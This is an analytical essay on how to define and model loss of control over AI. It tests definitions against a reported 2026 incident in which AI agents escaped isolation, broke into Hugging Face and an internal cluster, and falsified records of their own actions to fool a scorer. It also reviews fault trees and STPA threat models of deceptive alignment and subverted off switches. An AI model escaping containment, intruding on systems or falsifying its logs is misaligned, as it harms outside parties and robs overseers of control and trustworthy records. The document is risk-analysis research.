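| Failed stop order | Undetermined | The answer depends on the time limit and on what counts as the system |

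Only the Senate bill's definition clearly covers the intrusion. Under that definition, a chatbot that exceeds a word limit has also escaped control, so meeting it doesn't show that the intrusion was any worse than an ordinary malfunction.

The Code and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' definition both list abilities joined by "or", and neither settles whether people must lose one ability or all of them. OpenAI had lost at least one ability on each list and kept at least one, so the intrusion was a loss of control under both definitions if losing one is enough, and under neither if people must lose all of them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' warning levels are easier to apply, because Level 4 requires only one of several conditions. These include measurable harm and several warning signs in one case, and the intrusion met both.

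On Apollo Research's scale, a total cost of $10 million would score about 47 out of 100 and $100 million about 54. The threshold for Bounded loss of control is 62, so the true cost would have to be 14 times $100 million to reach it. Containment is harder to judge. Deviations are supposed to be fairly easy to contain, but agents were back on the internet two days after OpenAI repaired its server on 5 and 6 July. Stix and colleagues use a single dollar figure for both severity and persistence, so the score does not show how hard the agents were to contain.

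The definition based on a failed stop order works less well here than in the bank example. If the system is the group of agents in the tests, the event probably does not qualify, because OpenAI's engineers ended the runs soon after they decided to. If it is the whole family of research models, the event may qualify, because one version was still running six days after staff had reported the family shut down. There is no sign that the model resisted. The cause was apparently an incomplete list of what was running, which is a real control problem but a very different one from a model resisting shutdown.

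### A deeper breach that harmed nobody outside

A separate breach makes a useful comparison. It was the subject of the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's internal network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the virtual machines in which OpenAI runs its agents. They also gained access to some of the company's cloud credentials and created connections that could have exposed a small part of its infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

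The breaches of Hugging Face and of OpenAI's own cluster get almost the same verdicts. The main difference is on Apollo Research's scale, where the OpenAI breach would probably score lower because no other company had to clean up after it. Yet it was arguably the more serious threat to control, because it gave the agents power over part of the system meant to contain them rather than over another company's machines. Wijk and colleagues point out that this access probably made it feasible for agents to delete or edit the messages on their board, which were among the investigators' main sources. An engineer building a fault tree down from "nobody can stop the agents" would put this breach much closer to the top than the theft of a benchmark dataset.

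### When control was lost, if it was

One candidate for the date when OpenAI lost control is when the agents first acted outside their task. In the July tests that was 8 July, when they reached the internet and began passing messages. But in training, an agent had already tried to reach the internet on 8 May and failed, and others had succeeded on 26 May. These were different agents, and some came from different training runs. The date therefore depends on whether "control" means control of one agent, of a model, or of OpenAI's whole research environment.

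The date when agents entered another company's systems depends on what "entered" means. They first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of 11 July, but that morning they had already made a server disclose private data, and the day before they had collected the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users. On 26 May, in unrelated research, agents had used other people's credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. The date is clear only if the wording specifies what the agents must do, such as run their own commands.

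The third possibility is that nobody lost control, because people stopped the agents. It matters who stopped them, though. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, but the attack had already slowed because a large share of the agents' runs had ended together early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why they ended. OpenAI, the only party that could shut down the agents themselves, did not do so for another week, and during that time it did not know that it needed to.

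Reliability engineers would treat this as a hidden failure. OpenAI's off switch worked, but its isolation and monitoring did not. The isolation had failed by 8 July. The monitoring failure is harder to date, because the 27 June alert worked but the staff who investigated it let the run continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the system the company now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate comes from OpenAI's own test, run after it knew what to look for, but it supports the view that OpenAI could have regained control at any time. On the International AI Safety Report's definitions, then, there was no loss of control to assign a date to. An analyst studying how the barriers failed should use the 8 July date.

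### What people called it

OpenAI first called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". By late August it was calling the event a "warning shot" that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", which does not classify the event itself as one. Wijk and colleagues call it a "hacking incident" and discuss it as a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents pursued aims their developer did not intend.

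Journalists and critics were less careful about the definition, or perhaps less worried about it. The headline of Booth (2026), *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, states the loss of control as fact. One critic told Fortune (2026) that the hack should be a wake-up call "to take loss of control seriously". Willison calls it an "accidental attack", which implies that nobody at OpenAI intended it. Schneier compares it to the Morris Worm, which a graduate student released in 1988 and which spread further across the early internet than he had intended. Schneier asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law used to convict the student. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reports that some people wanted more detail from OpenAI while others criticised it.

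A person could consistently use all four names because each describes a different aspect of the incident. "Hack" describes what the agents did to Hugging Face, "misalignment" describes why they did it, "accidental" describes OpenAI's intentions, and "lost control" describes the relation between OpenAI and its agents.

### What regulators decided

California came closest to an official classification. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to his office within 15 days.

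Most of the categories in the law clearly do not apply. Loss of control, theft of a model's weights, and tampering with them count only if they kill or injure someone. The intrusion also was not harm from a catastrophic risk. The law does list cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, which this was, but the harm was far below the thresholds for deaths and damage.

It is less clear whether the intrusion fits the remaining category, which covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the agents in their transcripts had falsified part of the record of their own actions. ExploitGym tests hacking and is not designed to elicit deception. But every falsification they found was a small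 trial, and where agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer and never a person. Lawyers could disagree about whether fooling a developer's scorer is deceiving the developer, and whether small trials show a materially greater risk. Snow spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published this evidence.

The relevant duties under the EU AI Act may not apply to the intrusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that these duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5 percent of the attacking agents. OpenAI did report a separate event, in which its agents took over a German wiki and outside researchers noticed, but filing a report does not mean that the European Commission has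 accepted the event as a serious incident.

The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classifies the intrusion as disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI system wrote the explanation, which carries a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but calling it critical infrastructure in the same sense as a power grid overstates its importance.

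### Where more facts would help, and where only better wording would

Some of the verdicts remain open partly because evidence is missing. Somani and colleagues' phrase "potentially catastrophic" refers to what could have happened, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Experiments on the same model could help answer that, but OpenAI has locked the model away. A published estimate of the total cost would make the Apollo Research score more certain, but is very unlikely to change the category.

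The Code's drafters could settle its verdict by replacing "or" with "any of" or "all of". More evidence would not settle it, because nobody disputes that OpenAI failed to direct the agents and later shut them down. More evidence also would not settle which system the stop-order wording refers to. The dispute over whether the agents meant to steal answers or study the scorer does not affect any verdict in the table, because both were outside the task.

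The stop-order wording also misses the twelve days when nobody gave an order because nobody responsible knew one was needed. An analyst could fix this by starting the clock earlier, with the wording "an AI system acts outside the limits its operator set, and is still doing so T hours later". The clock then runs from 8 July to about 20 July, so the intrusion meets the definition for any T shorter than about twelve days, and does so at 8 July plus T. The wording names no cause, and it specifies whose limits matter. It would still include trivial cases, such as an agent that spends a week reading a website it was told to avoid, unless the analyst restricts it to limits that protect something people would mind losing.

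## Two fault trees of AI catastrophe, from 2016 and 2026

Researchers have already drawn fault trees with an AI catastrophe at the top. A 2016 tree starts from a superintelligence seizing control from humanity and causing a global catastrophe, and it includes no probabilities. A June 2026 tree starts from people losing control of advanced AI, with an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 by 2070. Both top events are loosely worded, which affects what readers can learn from the trees.

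### A superintelligence that takes over and does harm

The earlier tree comes from *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Barrett and Baum, 2017), first published online in July 2016. The model, ASI-PATH, covers artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI significantly more intelligent than people in every respect. In its scenario, people build a "seed" AI that can improve its own software or hardware. After many rounds of improvement, the AI has enough of an advantage over humanity to take over the world, and it uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe.

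The top three levels of the tree come down to one line:

Catastrophe = (P and S and C) and (H and G and D)

The first bracket covers how the AI gains its advantage: runaway improvement of this kind is possible (P), someone builds a seed AI (S), and containment fails (C). The second covers why it then does harm: people fail to give it safe goals (H), it does not develop them by itself (G), and nobody deters it (D). Since every gate is an AND, preventing any one of the six would prevent the catastrophe.

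Some gates lower in the tree are uncertain. Barrett and Baum list four safety measures that people could build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction while it improves, and any other measure. They do not know whether an AI would need all four or only one, so they label the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure has a 30 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. If any one measure is enough, the AI is unsafe only if all four fail, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent. If the AI needs all four, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate a probability, which is reasonable because one version is presumably right and research might show which.

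The same remedy does not work for the word "catastrophe". Barrett and Baum are "intentionally mute" on what counts as one, apart from giving human extinction as an example. Their only position is that a superintelligence with the power to take over is not in itself a catastrophe, which implies that humanity losing control of its future is not inherently catastrophic either. They call this position contestable and adopt it only as a starting point. They also say that the moral questions affect how people should judge a particular seed AI but not the modelling.

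That last claim holds only if the starting point does. Suppose a superintelligence takes over, keeps everyone healthy and rich, and never lets people govern themselves again. Under Barrett and Baum's assumption, no catastrophe has occurred. Someone who considers the permanent loss of self-government catastrophic would delete the second bracket, because the first is enough. If the first bracket had a 10 percent probability, and the second a 30 percent probability given the first, the probability of catastrophe would be 3 percent in the original tree and 10 percent in the shortened one. This disagreement is about values, so no discovery about AI would resolve it.

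The tree also does badly on the cause test, because its top event includes both a superintelligence and how it arises. Barrett and Baum chose this narrow scope deliberately and acknowledge that other AI scenarios could do great harm. But an analyst studying how AI might cause a global catastrophe would need a broader tree.

### Where the 1 in 8 comes from

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses a bow-tie diagram. The diagram joins a fault tree, which traces how a central event could come about, to an event tree, which traces what could follow. The central event is "loss of human control over advanced AI with autonomous strategic agency". This definition does not specify how long the loss must last, how hard control must be to regain, or whose control counts.

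The researchers name six threats, give each a starting probability, and multiply that by the chance that each barrier against the threat fails. The barriers against recursive self-improvement, for example, are containment, limits on computing power, and alignment, meaning techniques for keeping an AI's goals in line with people's.

| Threat | Starting probability | Chance that each barrier fails | Contribution |
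|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 0.15 | 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 0.18 | 0.50 × 0.55 × 0.40 | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment (the AI only pretends to share people's goals) | 0.20 | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 | 2.7% |
| Loss of corrigibility | 0.12 | 0.55 × 0.50 × 0.45 | 1.5% |
| Subverted off switches | 0.14 | 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.40 | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | 0.45 × 0.55 | 2.5% |

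Before rounding, the contributions add up to 12.4 percent. In the Monte Carlo simulation of the title, the researchers repeated the sum 1,000 times, each time drawing every input at random from a range around its central value. The median result was 12.8 percent, and 90 percent of the results lay between 11.3 and 14.4 percent.

The inputs are much less certain than that interval suggests. The researchers took them from sources such as Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, a survey of AI experts, and reports by RAND and the company Gladstone AI. In the appendix, they often acknowledge that no source gives the figure they use. They infer a containment failure rate of 50 to 70 percent partly from informal role-playing experiments, in which a person playing a confined AI often persuaded a human guard to let it out. Carlsmith's and Ord's probabilities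 are for existential catastrophe, whereas the preprint's event can also lead to breakdowns from which society recovers.

The interval is narrow mainly because the simulation draws 23 inputs independently, so high and low draws tend to cancel out. When the researchers moved all six starting probabilities down or up together, the result ranged from 8.2 to 17.9 percent. They also acknowledge that the barriers may not be independent, since an AI that could deceive its monitors might defeat several barriers at once. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as possible, only the best barrier against each threat would make a difference, and the total would be about 38 percent.

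The wording of the top event also affects the result. The misuse threat is the "weaponization of aligned AI", in which someone uses an obedient system to do harm. If loss of control means that no one controls the system, this threat cannot cause it, and removing the threat lowers the total from 12.4 to 10.0 percent, below the preprint's 90 percent interval. Other parts of the diagram overlap with the top event or with one another. An AI that has subverted every off switch is arguably already out of control, so this threat is nearly the same as the top event. The irreversible lock-in of values appears as both a threat and a consequence.

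### Can losing control be nearly harmless?

According to the preprint's abstract, the expected severity given the top event is 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers take this as a sign that measures to limit the damage would work in most scenarios. Taken literally, such a low average implies that most cases of losing control of an advanced AI would resemble the small acts of disobedience that the U.S. Senate bill would count. A 1 in 8 probability of the top event by 2070 would then be surprisingly low.

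The preprint's other figures contradict that reading. One of its six consequences, the permanent lock-in of an AI's values, has a severity of 9. The two safeguards against this fail with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.65, so the chance of lock-in once people have lost control is 39 percent. This consequence alone contributes 0.39 × 9, or 3.5, to the expected severity, nearly twice the reported total.

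The six consequences add up to 14.1, which is above the top of the scale because several can happen in the same future. But the preprint's formula also multiplies by the probability of losing control, 0.128, which gives 1.8. The reported 1.85 therefore seems to be an average over all futures, including the roughly 87 percent in which nobody loses control. The match is not exact, and a peer reviewer would probably have asked about the difference.

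A better measure would be the severity of the worst consequence in each future where people lose control. If the consequences are independent, the preprint's inputs imply that this severity averages about 7.9 and is at least 7 in about 85 percent of those futures. A policymaker who relied on the abstract would therefore greatly underestimate how grave the top event is. In the other 15 percent, none of the listed consequences follows. The preprint counts these futures as occurrences of its top event, but ASI-PATH would not count them as catastrophes.

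### What borderline cases do to a probability

Suppose an analyst simulates 1,000 possible futures. People clearly lose control of an AI system for good in 20 of them and clearly keep it in 920. The other 60 are borderline. In some, for instance, people regain control after a month at great expense, and in others they could switch the system off but depend on it too much to try. The probability of losing control is 2 percent if no borderline case counts as a loss and 8 percent if they all do.

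If a regulator wants the probability to be below 5 percent, the analyst can neither support nor refute a claim that it is. Only a decision about the wording would narrow the range from 2 to 8 percent. Running a million futures would measure the three shares more exactly but leave the range where it was. Counting each borderline case as half would give exactly 5 percent, but that makes sense only when a fact is missing and could turn out either way. Here the analyst already knows everything that happens in each future.

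Vagueness does not matter when the limit lies outside the range. The same simulation supports a claim of "below 10 percent" and refutes one of "below 1 percent", however one classifies the borderline cases.

The range can widen as it passes up a tree. If two independent events each have a probability between 2 and 8 percent, an OR gate gives a result between about 4 and 15 percent. An AND gate gives a result between 0.04 and 0.64 percent, so the highest value is 16 times the lowest instead of 4 times. A tree with several vague conditions under AND gates, such as ASI-PATH, could produce a range too wide to use.

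Fault tree analysts have had a way to express such ranges for decades. *A probabilistic foundation for vagueness and imprecision in fault-tree analysis* (Guth, 1991) proposed carrying a lower and an upper bound on each probability. A basic event can be true, false or unknown, and the analyst combines all three values at each gate. For the simulated futures the bounds would be 2 and 8 percent, so the regulator could at least see that the 5 percent limit falls inside the disputed range, which a single figure would hide.

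*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI risks are too new for exact probabilities and recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. A band from 1 to 10 percent contains both 2 and 8 percent, so the disagreement about borderline cases would not affect the result, but it would still affect the decision if the regulator's limit were 5 percent.

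### The case against fault trees for gradual loss of control

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection to fault trees, event trees and bow-ties in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They rejected these methods for studying AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. They argue that the methods trace accidents to the failure of individual parts and so miss dangers that arise from how the parts interact. The methods also assume "a clearly identifiable triggering event", which may not exist when people lose control gradually.

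The point about parts is weaker than the point about the trigger, because fault trees can include more than broken parts, as NASA's manual shows. Analysts tend to overlook interactions, but they can correct this habit. Wisakanto and colleagues give a better reason to doubt trees built from parts. Engineers can break a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, each with a known failure rate, but nobody can break down a modern neural network in this way. An AI system can also develop new ways to fail that nobody put on the diagram.

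The objection about the trigger needs restating before it applies to fault trees. An event tree begins with a trigger, but a fault tree begins with an outcome, which several slow developments could combine to cause. A fault tree still needs a moment at which the outcome becomes true. In the earlier example, where a bank gradually stops checking its AI agent's work, there are several candidates for that moment and no obvious trigger.

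Bow-ties depend even more on the moment of the central event, because they separate safeguards that prevent it from those that limit the damage afterwards. If the bank's managers brought back weekly reviews halfway through the decline, it would be hard to say which side of the diagram the reviews belonged on. The 2026 preprint has this problem, since it lists redundant kill switches as prevention and emergency shutdown protocols as damage limitation, although both are ways of turning off an AI.

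A gradual loss may also reinforce itself. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes loss of control as an unfolding process in which one breach leads to others. For example, an AI system might help defeat a law on oversight, and the weaker oversight might then let it gain more influence. A fault tree cannot contain a loop, because every branch must lead upwards to the top event, so the analyst would have to draw the same branch again for each round. The essay also describes a possible final "point of no return". That could serve as a top event, but people might not recognise it until years later, if at all.

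Carlucci and colleagues also doubt that anyone can yet quantify the risk of loss of control by any method, because there is no accepted way to divide the process into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate a rate, and tests of how AI systems tend to behave are too immature to fill the gap. Their criticism applies well to the preprint, whose inputs are mostly inferences from other people's guesses.

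### Several thresholds, more states, or no numbers

Some researchers at SaferAI, a research organisation where one of Carlucci's co-authors works, still support these methods. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue for adapting fault trees and bow-ties to AI. The central event in their example bow-tie is "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent". "Effective" and "powerful" are both vague, so the event would need a more precise definition before anyone could use it in a calculation.

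An analyst could deal with the vagueness by drawing several trees at different thresholds. Apollo Research's severity scale would give one tree for Bounded loss of control and another for Strict, but those categories depend on cost, so durations would work better. The top event could be the failed stop order, with a time limit of an hour, a day or a month. If the system was still acting past those limits in 80, 50 and 20 of the 1,000 futures, the analyst could report probabilities of 8, 5 and 2 percent and say exactly what each one meant.

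Touzet and colleagues recommend a similar approach for damage, using an exceedance curve or, ideally, a family of curves to show how far the estimates differ. Separate trees are worth the extra work because the causes differ from tree to tree. A system might run for an hour after a stop order because nobody was on call, but to run for a month it would probably need copies on machines its operator could not reach.

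Thresholds help only if the cases lie along a scale. The disagreement over whether losing self-government is a catastrophe is not about where to draw a line, so ASI-PATH would need one tree for each view. That is easy, since the second tree is just the first bracket, but someone would still have to decide which tree should guide policy.

Another reply is to allow events more than two states, so that control could be intact, weakened or lost. This describes the bank better than a yes or a no, and the analyst does not have to choose a single moment when control was lost. But the model becomes larger, because six yes-or-no conditions have 64 combinations and six three-state conditions have 729. AND and OR are also no longer enough to specify what each combination leads to. Analysts can handle this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table of its probabilities for every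 combination of its causes' states. Touzet and colleagues favour such networks because they represent dependence between events and analysts can update them as evidence arrives. But a third state adds a second unclear boundary, since informed observers would have to agree on when control had weakened as well as when it was lost.

The most modest reply is to use trees only to organise thought. Barrett and Baum present ASI-PATH partly as a communication tool that shows where the main uncertainties are and which early developments to watch. A tree used this way can have a vague top event, provided that its readers would draw roughly the same branches beneath it. The "AND/OR?" gates are probably ASI-PATH's most useful feature, because they show safety researchers which question to answer next. Analysts may still draw different trees for the same problem, but Carlucci and colleagues concede that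 the same is true of the methods they prefer.

Once a fault tree exists, there is a risk that people will put numbers on it. Barrett and Baum call quantifying ASI-PATH an important task for future work, and a percentage is easier to quote than the assumptions behind it. The 2026 preprint might have been more useful without its headline figure. Its diagram shows alignment techniques as a barrier against three of the six threats and limits on computing power as a barrier against three, so at least one of them applies to every threat except misuse. A weakness in either would open several routes at once, whether or not the borderline futures count as loss of control.

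## Two STPA studies, and whether losing control is a loss or a hazard

After rejecting fault trees, Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code with limited supervision, inside a company that develops advanced AI. They pieced the company together from public documents, so their findings do not describe any real developer. Six months earlier, Barrett and colleagues had used STPA to sort the ways people could lose control of systems that contain AI. Sean Fillingham worked on both studies, but the 2026 study lists losing control as a loss, while the 2025 study treats it mainly as a route to other losses.

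### Six losses and eight hazards at an AI developer

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI's changes to a company's code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment in time to prevent serious harm to the company or society. Ordinary bugs and management failings count only if they plausibly contribute to that state.

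The system boundary is the boundary of the company, and the stakeholders are the developer and its executives. The study gives six losses that they would find unacceptable:

- L-1: loss of trade secrets or other intellectual property
- L-2: breaches of the company's own ethical standards or safety policies
- L-3: damage to the company's reputation
- L-4: lower revenue or shareholder value
- L-5: failure to comply with regulations, or a weaker legal position
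- L-6: "loss of human agency or control over internal infrastructure or codebase"

The researchers concentrate on L-1 and L-6. They also identify eight hazards and, in an appendix, trace each one to the losses it could lead to.

| Hazard | L-1 secrets | L-2 ethics and safety policy | L-3 reputation | L-4 revenue | L-5 legal standing | L-6 control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-1: The AI has more permissions than its task requires | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
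| H-2: AI output goes into use without effective independent checks | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| H-3: Critical monitoring data reach people only after automated filtering | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| H-4: Safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| H-5: The AI has a task beyond its validated range | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| H-6: The AI works faster than its overseers can detect and intervene | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
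| H-7: The AI influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data meant to keep it safe | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| H-8: Dependence on the AI prevents safe rollback or shutdown | | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Hazards leading to this loss | 6 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

All eight hazards lead to loss of reputation and seven lead to loss of control, so neither loss distinguishes them much. Ranking the losses, as Leveson and Thomas suggest, would not always help. If the company ranked reputation first, all eight hazards would tie, and if it ranked control first, only H-5 would rank below the others. Loss of revenue distinguishes the hazards best, because only three of them lead to it.

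Even the single gap in the L-6 column is doubtful, because a hazard needs to lead to a loss only in worst-case conditions. An agent given a task beyond its validated range, such as reorganising staff access rights, could lock every engineer out of the company's servers. In bad enough conditions, nearly any hazard leads to nearly any loss. Carlucci and colleagues drew 37 of the 48 possible links between hazards and losses. The sample hazards in the STPA Handbook have only 24 of 64 possible links, partly because they come from systems as different as satellites and nuclear plants.

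Counting the links for each hazard would also be misleading. H-8 has the fewest links, yet a company that cannot safely shut down its agent is closer to losing control than one whose agent has a few permissions too many. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards because they had no data on how often each one occurs or how bad the consequences would be.

L-6 matters more to the analysis than its crowded column suggests. H-7 and H-8 lead to only one of the two losses the researchers concentrate on, and that is L-6. Without it, being unable to shut the agent down would be a hazard only because it could damage the company's reputation and revenue, which is an odd reason to worry about it. The reputation loss adds much less, because companies generally lose reputation only after something else has gone wrong.

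### Harm to people outside the company

None of the six losses is a death. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the developer's perspective appears to understate the stakes, but they keep to it. They treat society as a higher-level stakeholder affected by the company's outputs. Theft of a model is a loss of intellectual property at the company's level and could be uncontrolled proliferation at society's level. They leave deaths, and the loss of human agency over critical infrastructure or the whole planet, to the higher level. They argue that mixing the two levels would blur the system boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to produce actionable requirements.

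The Handbook does not require this separation, because only the hazards have to be within the operators' control. The people who die in its nuclear example live outside the plant. Carlucci and colleagues could have listed deaths as a loss without moving the boundary, because every hazard would still have been a state of the company's own system.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they downloaded another company's private code. Because of the exclusion, that harm would count on this list mainly as damage to OpenAI's reputation or legal standing, or as a breach of its own safety policies. Damage to reputation is a poor measure of harm to outsiders, because a company keeps its reputation if its agent hurts people and nobody finds out. The researchers' definition of loss of control is broader than the losses they analysed, because it mentions serious harm to society.

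Their approach is easier to defend as a division of labour. A developer can act on "revoke permissions the agent doesn't need" but can do little with "prevent the loss of human agency over the planet". This division requires someone to carry out the higher-level analysis and pass its requirements down to the developer, as regulators do for nuclear plants.

### One loss for an intelligence agency

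Barrett and colleagues work at a more general level. They use the accident model on which Leveson based STPA, in which a system is safe as long as its controllers keep it within its safety constraints. They write that if a system with such controls goes outside those constraints, it has done so because control has been lost. On this account, any unsafe state of such a system is a loss of control, even if no AI has disobeyed anyone.

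This differs sharply from what most published definitions mean by losing control. Suppose a diabetic patient mistakenly orders her automatic insulin pump to deliver a fatal dose, and the pump refuses. Under the U.S. Senate bill, this could be a loss-of-control scenario because the pump disobeyed an instruction. In Barrett and colleagues' framework, control remains intact because the dose stayed within its safe limits, and it would have been lost if the pump had obeyed.

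The framework also changes the date at which control is lost. Barrett and colleagues say that controls can decay for some time before then, as organisations grow complacent or operators' understanding goes out of date. Some later event then exposes the weakness. In the earlier example of a bank that stops checking its agent's work, control would be lost at the agent's first harmful act, rather than when the last engineer who could have stopped it left. An analyst who prefers the earlier date can get it by making "someone on duty can stop the agent" a safety constraint.

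In the study, a loss can be any harmful real-world outcome, such as human extinction, economic collapse or authoritarian control. Barrett and colleagues demonstrate the framework on an imaginary intelligence agency, where an AI agent reads the chats of people suspected of terrorism and flags any bomb plot to human officers. The example has one loss, "bomb exploding in a crowded area", and one hazard, "unidentified bombing threat".

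The loss does well on the verdict and date tests, since people can tell whether and when a bomb has gone off. It does worse on the cause test, because the bomb is a cause of the harm people care about. The definition excludes a shooting planned in the same chats and a bomb that killed one person in an empty street, but includes a bomb that went off in a crowd and hurt nobody. A later table in the same study gives the loss as "severe injury and loss of life", which is better.

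The hazard also needs to be limited to what the agency can control. A plot that nobody discussed in the monitored chats is an unidentified threat too, but this system could do nothing about it. Defining the hazard as "a bomb plot appears in the monitored chats and the system does not flag it" would exclude such plots.

The agency in the example wants to limit false alarms, but if the only loss is a "bomb exploding in a crowded area", the only reason to do so is that too many alarms might hide a real one. If the agency had unlimited staff, the safest system by this measure would flag every conversation. One row of the later table adds people affected by false alarms to the loss, so analysts have to look for ways the system could send armed police to an innocent person's house.

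### How much depends on who does the analysis

Carlucci and colleagues say that identifying losses, drawing the boundary and deciding who the controllers are all require interpretation. Different analysts using the same sources, they say, would plausibly arrive at different control structures and hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to make judgements open to inspection rather than remove them, and they describe their results as one defensible application. They did not measure the variation, which would have required several teams to analyse the same company separately.

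An earlier STPA study by Simon Mylius provides some indirect evidence. According to Carlucci and colleagues, it concentrated on L-1, the loss of secrets. Barrett and colleagues describe its subject as an AI coding agent for research and development, which is a similar system. An analysis that listed only L-1 as a loss would have no reason to include H-7 or H-8, so it would omit the company's inability to shut the agent down.

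Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three more AI systems: an alert for blood infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They identified 14 losses, only two of which are deaths or injuries. Seven concern performance, such as lost time, money or reputation. The other five are what they call sociotechnical harms, including loss of privacy, creativity, and "comfort and autonomy". They argue that engineers agree an aircraft that could crash is unsafe, whereas people dispute what counts as harm from AI.

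The lead author carried out the steps for all three systems, but with different help. For the infection alert, she met a developer and a data scientist and relied mainly on a published paper. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The list for the infection alert includes the physician's reputation but not the babies' parents. An analyst who had interviewed parents might have added them.

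The variation matters less in STPA than it would in a fault tree, where a different top event produces a different tree. If any one loss were removed from Carlucci and colleagues' list, every hazard would still be linked to at least two losses. A harm that no stakeholder mentioned is a bigger problem, because analysts have no reason to look for its causes.

### The case on each side

Barrett and colleagues report two positions on whether losing control of an AI is itself a loss. In their summary, Francesca Gomez counts it as a harm alongside financial loss and loss of life, and sees it as a psychological harm that people should prevent regardless of its other consequences. They say the more common position is that losing control puts a system in a hazardous state, which may or may not lead to harm. For example, someone whose well-being depends on a system that nobody controls is in danger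 but has not yet been harmed.

A better argument than the psychological version of Gomez's is that people value governing their own affairs, and lose something when they can't, even if they are comfortable and never notice. The psychological version implies that the bank staff in the earlier example would be unharmed as long as they were content, because people who don't know they have lost control suffer no distress. Someone who values humanity's control over its future for its own sake will want loss of control on the list of losses. STPA allows that, since the stakeholders decide what is unacceptable.

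The opposing argument is that losing control fits the definition of a hazard, because it is a system state that engineers can act to prevent and that leads to harm when conditions are bad. Leveson and Thomas give "an aircraft that is uncontrolled" as an example of an unsafe condition, and nobody lists it beside the passengers' deaths as a separate loss. *Engineering a Safer World* also supports this reading, because a breach that escalates over time is easier to describe as a worsening state than as a single harm. So does the field's tradition. Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) write in *Risk of What?* that system safety has for decades meant reducing physical harm to people, property and the environment, but they add that governments and researchers now consider this necessary but not sufficient for AI.

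Neither the word "loss" nor the Handbook's examples settle whether losing control is a loss or a hazard. The Handbook lists "Aircraft airframe integrity is lost" as a hazard. It lists "Loss of mission" as a loss, but treats a drone that "does not complete surveillance mission" as a hazard leading to that loss, although the two are almost the same event. Writers on AI also mix the categories. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that a Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, and that a 2023 paper by Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch lists security breaches as harms.

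In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They distinguish losing control of an AI from losing control of what people care about, such as the food supply, and argue that either can happen without the other. Whether people have lost control also depends on which people and at what level, so they can lose control of a detail while keeping control of the whole.

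A patient whose insulin pump sets the dose has less control over the pump than one who sets it by hand. But she can sleep through the night and eat when she likes, so she may have more control over her life. If losing control of a machine were always a harm in itself, installing the pump would harm her. Chin and colleagues also cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that control over oneself is usually good but control over other people, as in slavery, is not.

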